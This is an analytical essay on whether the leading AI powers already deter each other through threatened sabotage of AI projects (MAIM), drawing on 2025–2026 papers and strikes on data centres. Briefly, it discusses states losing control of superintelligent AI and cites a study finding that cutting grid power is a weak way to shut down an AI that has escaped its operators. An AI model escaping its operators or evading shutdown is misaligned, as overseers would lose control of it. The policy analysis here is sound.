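# Do Leading AI Powers Already Deter Each Other by the Threat of Sabotage?

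## What does it mean to say that sabotage deterrence already exists?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed description of relations between the leading AI powers. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, they would sabotage its AI projects, and the expectation of sabotage would keep it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the term and argued that this condition holds by default, without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

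The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. If the claim about AI is right, the most dangerous kind of AI race is already restrained, and governments mainly have to preserve that restraint. If it is wrong, a government that trusted it would be relying on a restraint its rivals do not feel. It therefore matters what "already" covers, and the paper and its authors' later statements use the word in more than one sense.

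### The argument of the 2025 paper

The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues against an American "Manhattan Project" that would reach superintelligence first and leave other countries to accept American terms. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that competition with China had become too close for the United States to count on a substantial lead. He also thought that rivals would not let such a project finish, for reasons set out in the case for MAIM.

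The argument starts from a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states most briefly. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of the system or lose it. If it keeps control, it could turn the system against its rivals, perhaps by developing weapons or missile defences that cancel their nuclear deterrents. The paper calls a lead of that size a strategic monopoly. If the state loses control, the system endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in building it. A rival can therefore fear the project without deciding whether superintelligence can be controlled, as long as it believes that superintelligence is possible and that another state is getting close to it.

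Hendrycks and colleagues regard a large AI project as relatively easy to sabotage and expect threatened states to sabotage it. In their account, the leaders of a state considering such a bid foresee this, conclude that the bid would fail or bring on an attack, and hold off. In the words of the executive summary, no power "dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

That last step requires the paper to make a claim about what leaders think, in addition to its claims about the vulnerability of data centres and the interests of states. Even if a project is exposed to sabotage and rivals are eager to carry it out, the state that owns the project may press ahead because its leaders have not noticed the danger or do not believe in it.

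The possible responses form an escalation ladder, ranked from mild to severe. The first is espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building. Next come covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable or slow a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They do not expect states to need the more severe responses, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be "pretty needless" if states had prepared less hostile options.

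### Deterrence, denial and punishment

Strategists have a fairly settled vocabulary for deterrence. *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (Mueller 2018), a primer by a RAND political scientist, defines it as leading someone to hold back from an act because they think or fear that going ahead would leave them worse off. One of the two main methods is deterrence by denial, which makes the act look likely to fail, as a good safe discourages a burglar. The other is deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds, as a prison sentence does. Mueller notes that the two can be hard to separate, because stopping an attacker almost always hurts the attacker too.

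MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial. A state that bids for dominance is supposed to expect that its project will fail and that it will also lose expensive hardware. Only the highest rungs of the escalation ladder, where a rival threatens things unrelated to AI, are punishment in the ordinary sense.

Mueller also argues that deterrence happens in the mind of the party that might act. The actual costs of acting matter only insofar as they shape that party's expectations. A state with a poor capacity for sabotage may therefore deter a rival that overrates it, while even a superb capacity won't deter a rival that has never considered the possibility.

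His other point is that physically removing a threat is not deterrence but what the strategist Thomas Schelling called brute force. For example, Israel wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor by bombing it in 1981, but any fear of attack had not stopped Iraq from building it. Likewise, if China crippled an American AI project, or the United States a Chinese one, the attack would show that sabotage is possible and that at least one government was willing to commit it, but it would also mean that deterrence had failed.

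The Osirak raid was a preventive attack, meaning that it aimed to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage before any assault by that rival was imminent. A preemptive attack answers an assault that is under way or about to begin. The usual example is Israel's strike in 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. Lawyers and strategists treat preemption as fairly uncontroversial and prevention as a war of choice, so the label affects how justified an attack seems. The 2025 paper uses the term preventive sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published six months later, mostly uses the term preemption, on the grounds that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. By the standard definitions, however, it is preventive to disable a project that is still months from completion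 and that its owner may never use against anyone.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side accepts that the other has nuclear weapons but deters it from using them. A state that launches a nuclear attack must expect a devastating reply, because enough of the victim's weapons, in submarines, silos and mobile launchers, will survive to deliver one. This surviving force, known as a secure second strike, removes the reward for attacking first. MAD therefore works by threatening punishment, which the victim carries out after the attack.

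MAIM requires an earlier response than MAD. The forbidden act is a development project, and the rival must respond before it succeeds, since a state that already had a controlled superintelligence might be impossible to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAD depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM resembles the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is apt, but it makes MAIM somewhat less like MAD, because the United States is trying to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, and the two countries do not deter each other by threatening each other's nuclear programmes.

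The change of timing makes a threat of sabotage more believable in one way and less believable in others. A nuclear power gains very little by retaliating after its cities have been destroyed, so strategists worried for decades about whether such threats were believable. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project achieves its aim of ending or delaying the project, so it has a better reason to follow through. But it has to strike first, at a country that has attacked nobody, based on a judgement about what an unfinished project will become. It also has to strike in time, whereas a nuclear power can still retaliate a day late.

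"Mutual" also means something different in MAIM than in MAD. In MAD, each side holds back because the other could retaliate. The two threats in MAIM are independent, since China's ability to disrupt an American project does not depend on whether the United States can disrupt a Chinese one. If only one country could disrupt the other's project, its threat might still deter, but the deterrence would not be mutual.

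In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney test MAIM against seven features that they think make MAD effective. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line. The victim can see it coming and knows who sent it. The means of retaliation very probably survive a first strike, and the retaliation very probably succeeds. Nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and everyone understands all of this. For AI, they find no clear line and no shared understanding, and they find visibility and attribution doubtful. They leave the other three features as open questions.

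Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Sabotage is not a response to an attack, so a state doesn't need a force that can survive one. The saboteur also doesn't need to be identifiable, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if it wouldn't know whom to blame. They add that MAD itself has worked even though conditions have often not matched its assumptions.

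The answer succeeds for two of the seven features, attribution and surviving retaliation, but does little for the others. A state that must act before a project is finished if anything needs a recognisable line and a clear view more than a state that waits for missiles to appear on its radar. A threat of denial is only as strong as the attack's chance of success. Shared understanding matters for every kind of deterrence, for the reason Mueller gives, and Wildeford and Delaney write that nations "do not yet operate under clear MAIM principles".

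Hendrycks relies less on the nuclear comparison than the acronym suggests. He told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the name largely to allude to MAD, and that both involve mutual vulnerability, which also exists for power grids and financial systems. China could take down an American grid, he said, but the United States would probably do the same in return. This is a real precedent for restraint between the two countries, but it rests on the threat of retaliation after an attack. It therefore better supports the general idea that rivals can live with mutual vulnerability than the specific idea that they will refrain from building something for fear of a preventive attack.

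### Exists, approaches or looms

The paper is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its claims range from a flat statement that MAIM exists to a statement that it might.

| Place in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Wording | What it asserts, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | MAIM "already describes" the strategic picture | The condition exists |
| Executive summary | States are "already approaching" it | It is near but not yet here |
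| Introduction | It "could emerge" | It is possible |
| Section on deterrence | It "looms" | It lies ahead |
| Same section, further on | "today's default condition" | The condition exists |
| Questions and answers | It "may soon exist" | It is possible before long |

Some of this variation in wording is ordinary looseness in a long document, but it also reflects a real ambiguity. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM can stabilize relations between states without lengthy negotiation, provided that states "collectively recognize" their situation. That condition matters because deterrence depends partly on recognition. If states have not yet recognized their situation, they may already be exposed to sabotage without being deterred by it.

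Hendrycks's remarks from the same month favour that reading. In his launch post for the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2025), he states flatly that rivals would sabotage an American Manhattan Project. Yet he accepts that they may not yet be aware of the threat such a project would pose to them, and predicts that they soon will be. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he went further and said he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not claim that China was already thinking in these terms, and he doubted that its leaders knew of the idea, since the paper had only just come out. He expected this to change as AI became more prominent and more decision makers came to share the view, common in San Francisco, that very powerful AI could be only years away.

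By September the default had a different name. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the situation that arises without further effort as "unstructured preemption", in which states feel driven to sabotage threatening projects but have no agreed limits or signals. In their telling, MAIM's proposals are meant to turn this into a more stable form of deterrence. In March, MAIM was today's default condition. In September the default was an impulse toward sabotage, and MAIM was what states could make out of it. The later version is more careful, and it concedes most of what a sceptic about the word "already" would ask for. (How much work the conversion takes, and whether something that needs such work deserves to be called a default, is a separate matter.)

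### Description and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether the paper predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they do. The two claims need different evidence. If states do not threaten or fear sabotage, the prediction is wrong, but the recommendation to start doing so could still be sound.

In an unsigned reply beneath their article, a defender of the paper accepts the criticism ("This could have been clearer in the paper") and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that certain features of AI development and world politics make deterrence attractive. States can watch and cripple rival projects that need vast concentrations of computing power, and they have an incentive to do so when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability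 as circumstances change, for instance if AI projects become less centralised or better protected.

This clarification narrows the descriptive claim a good deal. Capability and incentive are conditions under which deterrence might arise, but the reply does not say that any government currently refrains from anything because of them. It also grants that poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. It says neither is a serious problem, though, while security at AI companies is weak and there are few leading data centres.

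Other readers noticed the same mixing of description and advocacy. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, who thought well of the paper overall, objected that it repeatedly presented developments its authors wanted as inevitable, apparently as an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Even the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's own organisation, said that the authors "propose" a deterrence regime, which suggests that the regime does not already exist.

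The charge that the paper is prophecy has some substance, but it is less damaging here than it would be in most fields. Deterrence depends on beliefs, so a widely read paper which tells governments that their rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance can help make them expect it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted a strategy to be available when AI suddenly rose up the political agenda, and that the main task was "socializing it". This is a reasonable thing to attempt, but it means that the paper's confidence that deterrence already exists cannot count as evidence that it does, because the confident statements were partly meant to bring it about.

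### Four claims in one

The statement that sabotage deterrence already exists combines four propositions, each of which can be true or false separately:

1. Each side could disrupt the other's AI project.
2. Each side would want to, if the other made a bid for dominance.
3. Each side believes that the other would do it.
4. This belief restrains what each side builds.

The capability to sabotage a rival, the motive to do it, the rival's belief that it will happen and the rival's restraint are separate things, and evidence of one does not establish the next. Close allies could do great damage to each other's data centres but have no wish to. A government with both the capability and the motive might keep quiet about them, in which case its attack would come as a surprise and would have deterred nothing. A rival might also believe a threat that the government making it cannot carry out, since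 bluffs sometimes work. And a government that fully expects sabotage might guard its project more closely or hurry, rather than show restraint.

Restraint is the hardest of the four to establish, because inaction has many causes. Mueller observes that states mostly do not attack their neighbours even when no one is trying hard to deter them. Similarly, a state may not bid for AI dominance because it lacks the chips or the money, because its leaders doubt that superintelligence is near, or because they have never considered it. The absence of a bid is consistent with MAIM, but also with all of these explanations. To attribute it to deterrence, we would want some sign that leaders had an option they valued and gave it up because they feared sabotage.

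Which of the four claims must hold depends on the paper's wording. If "already" refers to mutual vulnerability, only the claim about capability has to hold. If it refers to the "unstructured preemption" of September 2025, the claim about motive must hold too. If it refers to a deterrence regime in the abstract's sense, comparable to the one that restrained the nuclear powers, all four must hold for the United States and China today, under their current leaders and with their current understanding of AI.

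The following sections test these propositions, starting with why a state would attack a rival's AI project rather than accept second place.

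## Why would a state attack a rival's AI project rather than accept falling behind?

Countries often fall behind one another in technology, and they normally respond by copying, buying or investing. China trailed the West in jet engines and advanced chips for decades without attacking Western factories. The case for MAIM therefore needs a reason why falling behind in superintelligence would be so much worse that a nuclear power would rather attack another nuclear power than accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the winner might become strong enough to override everyone else, or might lose control of the AI it had built.

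### What the trailing state would fear

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone possesses superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how such a country might gain a strategic monopoly by using AI systems that outperformed human scientists and engineers to develop missile defences, comprehensively destructive cyberweapons and new kinds of drone. They attach more importance to the pace of development than to any single weapon, because the leading state could keep fielding new weapons before its rivals could counter the last.

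This argument rests mainly on the threat to nuclear deterrents. A country with a smaller economy and weaker conventional forces can still feel fairly safe if it can destroy some of an attacker's cities. Without that ability, it would depend on the goodwill of the strongest state.

The winner could promise restraint, but a rival would have little reason to rely on the promise. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a government with such a lead would no longer face the international pressures that normally make governments keep their word. He considers whether the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and suspects that it would not want to limit itself that much. He also notes that a United States able to dominate China might still choose not to, judging that a confrontation would do more harm than good, particularly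 if some Chinese warheads had survived.

Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. This is one researcher's judgement about what China would come to expect, and it leaves a substantial chance that China would never have this motive to attack.

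A state may also have a separate fear, that its rival will lose control of its AI. This danger doesn't depend on the rival's intentions, so even a friendly government has a reason to object. But a government that takes the danger seriously has to worry about its own project too. Delaney therefore concludes that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own. So the fear of losing control gives states as much reason to agree to a mutual halt as to attack.

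### How a lead of months could grow

Both fears are more urgent if a rival could pull away quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now.

One illustration starts with an AI system that matches a world-class AI researcher and works 100 times as fast as a human, which its owner then copies 10,000 times. In principle, the copies could do the work of a million researchers, although research would not go a million times faster because experiments still need time and computing power. The argument requires far less, since even a tenfold speedup of the whole process would fit a decade of progress into a year.

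Suppose an American project starts a recursion six months before a Chinese project can, and research then goes ten times faster. In those six months, the American project makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If the Chinese project then starts its own recursion at the same speed, it remains five years behind by that measure, though only six months behind on the calendar.

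In this simple case, the delay between the two countries stays the same, but recursion means that much more technology is developed during it. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader can do something decisive in that time. It might field a new weapon or use its AI to interfere with the follower's project, a possibility Delaney raises. The follower might also progress more slowly throughout because it has fewer chips, and then the delay would grow too.

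Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could open up such a gap, since American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small gap before a recursion is a poor guide to the gap after one. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help make smarter ones. They also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion, and that a state can't stake its security on all of them being wrong.

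That is a good answer to the point about today's gap, although companies' plans are weak evidence of what they will achieve. It is a weaker answer to the other half of the objection, which is theft. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. If China could keep stealing weights well into an American recursion, it would restart from close to the American position each time and might never face a large gap. The main difficulty, as Delaney notes, is that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to keep up even with identical models.

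A trailing state also has a reason to leave the leader's project alone if it can steal the results. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, obtain the results by espionage, and count on putting them to better use. It would then want the American project to continue, because sabotage would destroy what it was copying. However, having a stolen copy of a dangerous system would not protect China if the Americans lost control of the original.

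### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

In a chapter in the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon challenges the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give a state a strategic monopoly. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and Fearon extends the term to include superintelligence. He argues that to cancel nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence against whatever the opponent launched. He thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

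A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success, because no real test data would exist. The defender could also add decoys or isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. A cyberattack would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

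Perfect defence looks harder still to him. Manoeuvring missiles and decoys can overwhelm an interceptor system, and a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A state facing an excellent shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance. (Fearon mentions that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.)

He uses North Korea to show how little other advantages count once a state has a survivable arsenal. Its population is 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny by comparison. Yet American superiority in warheads and wealth has given the United States no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime give up its weapons. On this view, even explosive economic growth from AI would leave the winner unable to conquer China or dictate to it on vital matters.

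Some writers think faster research could overturn this. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, argues that AI-assisted research could make submarines and mobile launchers findable, missiles more precise and interception more effective. Its conclusion depends on AI also making large space infrastructure much cheaper.

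These scenarios make it less certain that submarines will stay hidden for decades. They are weaker evidence that a state could disarm a rival while it led by only months, since it would still have to build and deploy the satellites, sensors and interceptors. Pruet and colleagues report that the security experts they interviewed often saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb the technology to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

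Fearon makes a strong case that a state with superintelligence could not be confident of a disarming strike, which should discourage it from trying one. But the attacking state in MAIM is the one that fears such a strike, and the same uncertainty could alarm it, because it needs only to doubt that enough of its missiles would get through.

The weaker side could respond to that alarm in other ways. It could build more warheads, hide them better or find new ways to deliver them. Fearon cites the example of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have helped produce it. Russia worked around the shield rather than attack the United States to prevent its construction. This is probably the closest precedent for how a nuclear power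 acts when it fears for its deterrent, and it counts against the assumption that sabotage would come first. The precedent is imperfect because Russia had plenty of time. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia unveiled the torpedo in 2018. A state that expected to lose its deterrent within a year or two might think it had no time for such a workaround.

Fearon also acknowledges limits to his argument. He says AI might help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting would matter. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents, so his argument doesn't address the second motive, loss of control.

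### Whether the change will be sudden

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND publication, Mazarr disputes the idea that AI development is a race with a finish line. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. He also expects it to be uneven, because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making involve too much complexity and chance for more intelligence to translate directly into results. Even where AI helps a great deal, laboratories must validate discoveries and factories must make the products, which can take years. He thinks reaching superintelligence will also require several new technical approaches, which would make progress even more uneven.

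The point about unevenness fits the record well. Pruet and colleagues observe that progress has so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, as in mathematics. New developments could more easily overturn the claim about pace, and evidence from late 2026 is directly relevant to it.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This supports Mazarr. A laboratory can have AI write most of its code without pulling away from its competitors,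 and any extra progress may come from resources that competitors can also buy.

Seven weeks later the emphasis had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models. Both statements can be true, since AI assistance may have kept progress steady while the remaining problems got harder, or its effect may have grown since the October figures.

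The process Kavukcuoglu described also falls short of an intelligence recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because people were still doing part of the work. A Chinese report of the same remarks, 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), adds his assurance that Google would not give up human supervision entirely. A rival government could conclude from the remarks that the laboratory with the best models may get the most help in building better ones, but not that this laboratory has already pulled far ahead of its rivals.

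The sharpest sign of acceleration in AI is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which the company published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, in this case on OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from this data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

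At that rate, a six-month lead would equal about three and a half years of improvement at the earlier pace. Such an acceleration could turn a small gap into a large one. This one appeared in less than a year, which is a reason to doubt that progress must follow its old trend.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss is still some way from a strategic monopoly. It is not a sevenfold increase in scientific or military ability, and larger training runs or better human ideas can reduce loss too. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the largest effect would still be to come. Both companies are also American, so their figures indicate how fast the field's leaders are advancing but not whether Chinese laboratories are keeping up.

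The 2026 evidence makes a sudden gap in AI capability more plausible than Mazarr's essay suggests. It has little bearing on his argument that turning a better model into a usable weapon takes time, so the case for gradual change now depends more on that argument.

### Acting on beliefs

A government deciding whether to attack would not know who was right. Mueller applies to AI his view that deterrence depends on expectations. He argues that the true speed and consequences of progress matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. Leaders convinced that a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons might attack even if Fearon was right and the danger was imaginary. Leaders might also dismiss a real danger, and Mueller notes that those in China might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI developed by a private American laboratory. Mazarr accepts that belief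 in a rapid, all-or-nothing change could tempt states into destabilising acts, even if that belief is wrong.

Such beliefs can form on thin evidence. In September 2026, cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) relayed to Chinese readers a rumour that Google DeepMind was close to achieving recursive self-improvement. The article said Google had not confirmed the rumour, and also reported Amodei's view that progress had accelerated since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. Governments have better sources than technology news, but the rumour was circulating a month before DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

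A RAND exercise offers a little evidence that these beliefs change what people are willing to do. In the exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Because the participants faced no risk of nuclear retaliation, the exercise is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its strength.

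The fullest treatment of the motive is a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables from a later version:

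1. the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect;
2. how well the available preventive measures would work;
3. what those measures would cost;
4. whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, counting extreme demands from a stronger rival as conflict.

AI differs from ordinary competition most in the expected shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and little reason to risk an attack. According to the passages that Clark quotes, the odds of attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Recursion matters to the framework because it makes these last two expectations more reasonable. The METR figures strengthen the case for expecting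 rapid change, but they don't bear on whether an advantage would last.

Leaders who hold all these beliefs must also think that an attack would work and that they could bear the consequences. Burdette and Demelash observe that if AGI depends on huge concentrations of computing power, a state could make itself a less attractive target by dispersing and hardening its data centres and building spares. An attack also risks a general war, which could cause the destruction that the attacker was trying to avoid.

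The fourth variable, how much a state fears a rival's lead, depends more on politics than on technology. A lead would terrify a government if the rival were bent on destroying it, but might only worry a government that expected hard bargaining. An American superintelligence could overpower Britain as easily as it could overpower China, but Britain does not plan to attack American data centres. So the motive that Hendrycks and colleagues derive from the technology also requires a hostile relationship, and it would weaken if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

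Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they study preventive military action, and MAIM also includes steps well short of that, so their conclusion weakens the case for MAIM less than it might seem. A government that would never bomb a data centre might still disrupt one covertly, at much less risk.

The other main finding fits MAIM less well. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, like the first version of the paper, concludes that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack, whereas a trailing state must take an enormous risk based on a forecast. MAIM relies on the trailing state's threat of attack to restrain the leader. If the leader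 has the stronger motive, the more likely attack is one that secures its dominance.

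## Could each side disable the other's AI project, or only delay it?

Even a trailing state with a strong motive to attack would gain little if its rival could recover in a few weeks. Deterrence by denial works only if the leader expects its project to fail, or to be set back so far that it is no longer worth pursuing. Events in 2026 leave little doubt that a country can wreck data centres with conventional weapons, but it is much less clear that wrecking some of them would stop a large AI project. The length of the setback depends on how much computing power the attack removes and how quickly the owner can replace it.

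### Why large AI projects look exposed

The most capable AI models depend on a great deal of physical infrastructure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes amassing "compute" as the current route to better AI (CNAS 2025). Compute is the computing power of specialised chips, which developers house in massive data centres and use to train, improve and run their models. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Sites this large cannot be hidden or moved, unlike a missile submarine, which survives because its enemies cannot find it.

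Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can reliably defend data centres built above ground. Burying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and make construction take three to five times as long. The delay probably matters more than the money, because a country that spent years digging while its rival built on the surface could lose the lead it was trying to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider AI companies poorly secured against hackers and spies, so an attacker might not need to strike the buildings.

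The chip supply is also fragile because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The owner of a ruined site might wait a long time for replacements. An interruption at TSMC would slow a project's growth, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. The slowdown could be decisive over several years but would make little difference to a project a few months from completion.

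### Data centres under attack in 2026

Ukraine's campaign against Russian data centres is the best evidence so far of what such attacks achieve. Ukrainian drones hit five of them between 8 and 18 October 2026, according to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, one to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one to the social network VKontakte. The Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Another, at Kaluga, is Russia's largest data centre, with a capacity of 63 megawatts, and the attacks knocked several parts of it offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

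After the strikes, customers reported lasting disruption to banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and Yandex's AI chatbots, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but the drones hit three in four days. Two weeks after the first strike, most outside experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, though the companies had said little about the damage.

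Attacks on data centres can cause permanent losses. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a data centre of the Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September, according to Fortune, Amazon said it could not restore access to the data and other resources at two of the three. A Russian attack on Kyiv that month had a milder effect, disrupting internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

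These cases support the claim that data centres are vulnerable and suggest that physical damage can last for many months. They are less informative about whether an attack could stop a frontier AI project, one developing the most capable models. Russia is not among the leaders in AI, and the biggest American AI campuses are many times the size of the one at Kaluga. Ukraine was also in the fifth year of a full-scale war with a neighbour that did not have enough air defences to cover its territory, whereas the United States and China would have to attack each other across an ocean.

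Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes. Russia requires companies to keep their data inside the country, so those companies had fewer alternative sites to use when the sites failed. An AI developer with copies of its work in several countries would be closer to Ukraine's position.

Attacks on the electricity supply look less promising for a saboteur. Delaney includes energy infrastructure among the targets envisaged under MAIM. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They study whether American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, and they call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. Many of the obstacles they find are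 legal ones that a foreign government would ignore, but backup power would hinder a saboteur as much as it would the American authorities, at least until the fuel ran out.

### Saved progress and surviving sites

The main argument against denial is that an AI project can lose a lot of hardware without losing what it has learned. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. They track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended. At worst, they would lose the work done since the last uncorrupted copy.

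Abecassis also doubts that an attack on hardware would reach enough of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of its potential targets. AI hardware may be harder to attack as a whole, because it varies and is spread across different organisations and places. Its owners would probably notice the attack and contain it before it spread to most of their machines. Missiles and drones would also be unlikely to hit enough of the hardware, and using them would reveal that an attack had taken place.

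Within days of the MAIM paper's publication, three RAND researchers also questioned whether the threat was credible (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Mazarr later said that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that had to choose between nuclear war and an incomplete attack would have no good way to carry out the threat.

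The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a target. There may be hundreds of targets if they include every large building with AI chips, as well as power supplies and chip factories. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* put the number of major data centre campuses in the dozens, spread among several fairly independent companies. Only some of those could host the largest training runs, and a defender of the MAIM paper has argued that there are few leading data centres. An attacker with few targets and good intelligence might be able to disable them with conventional weapons.

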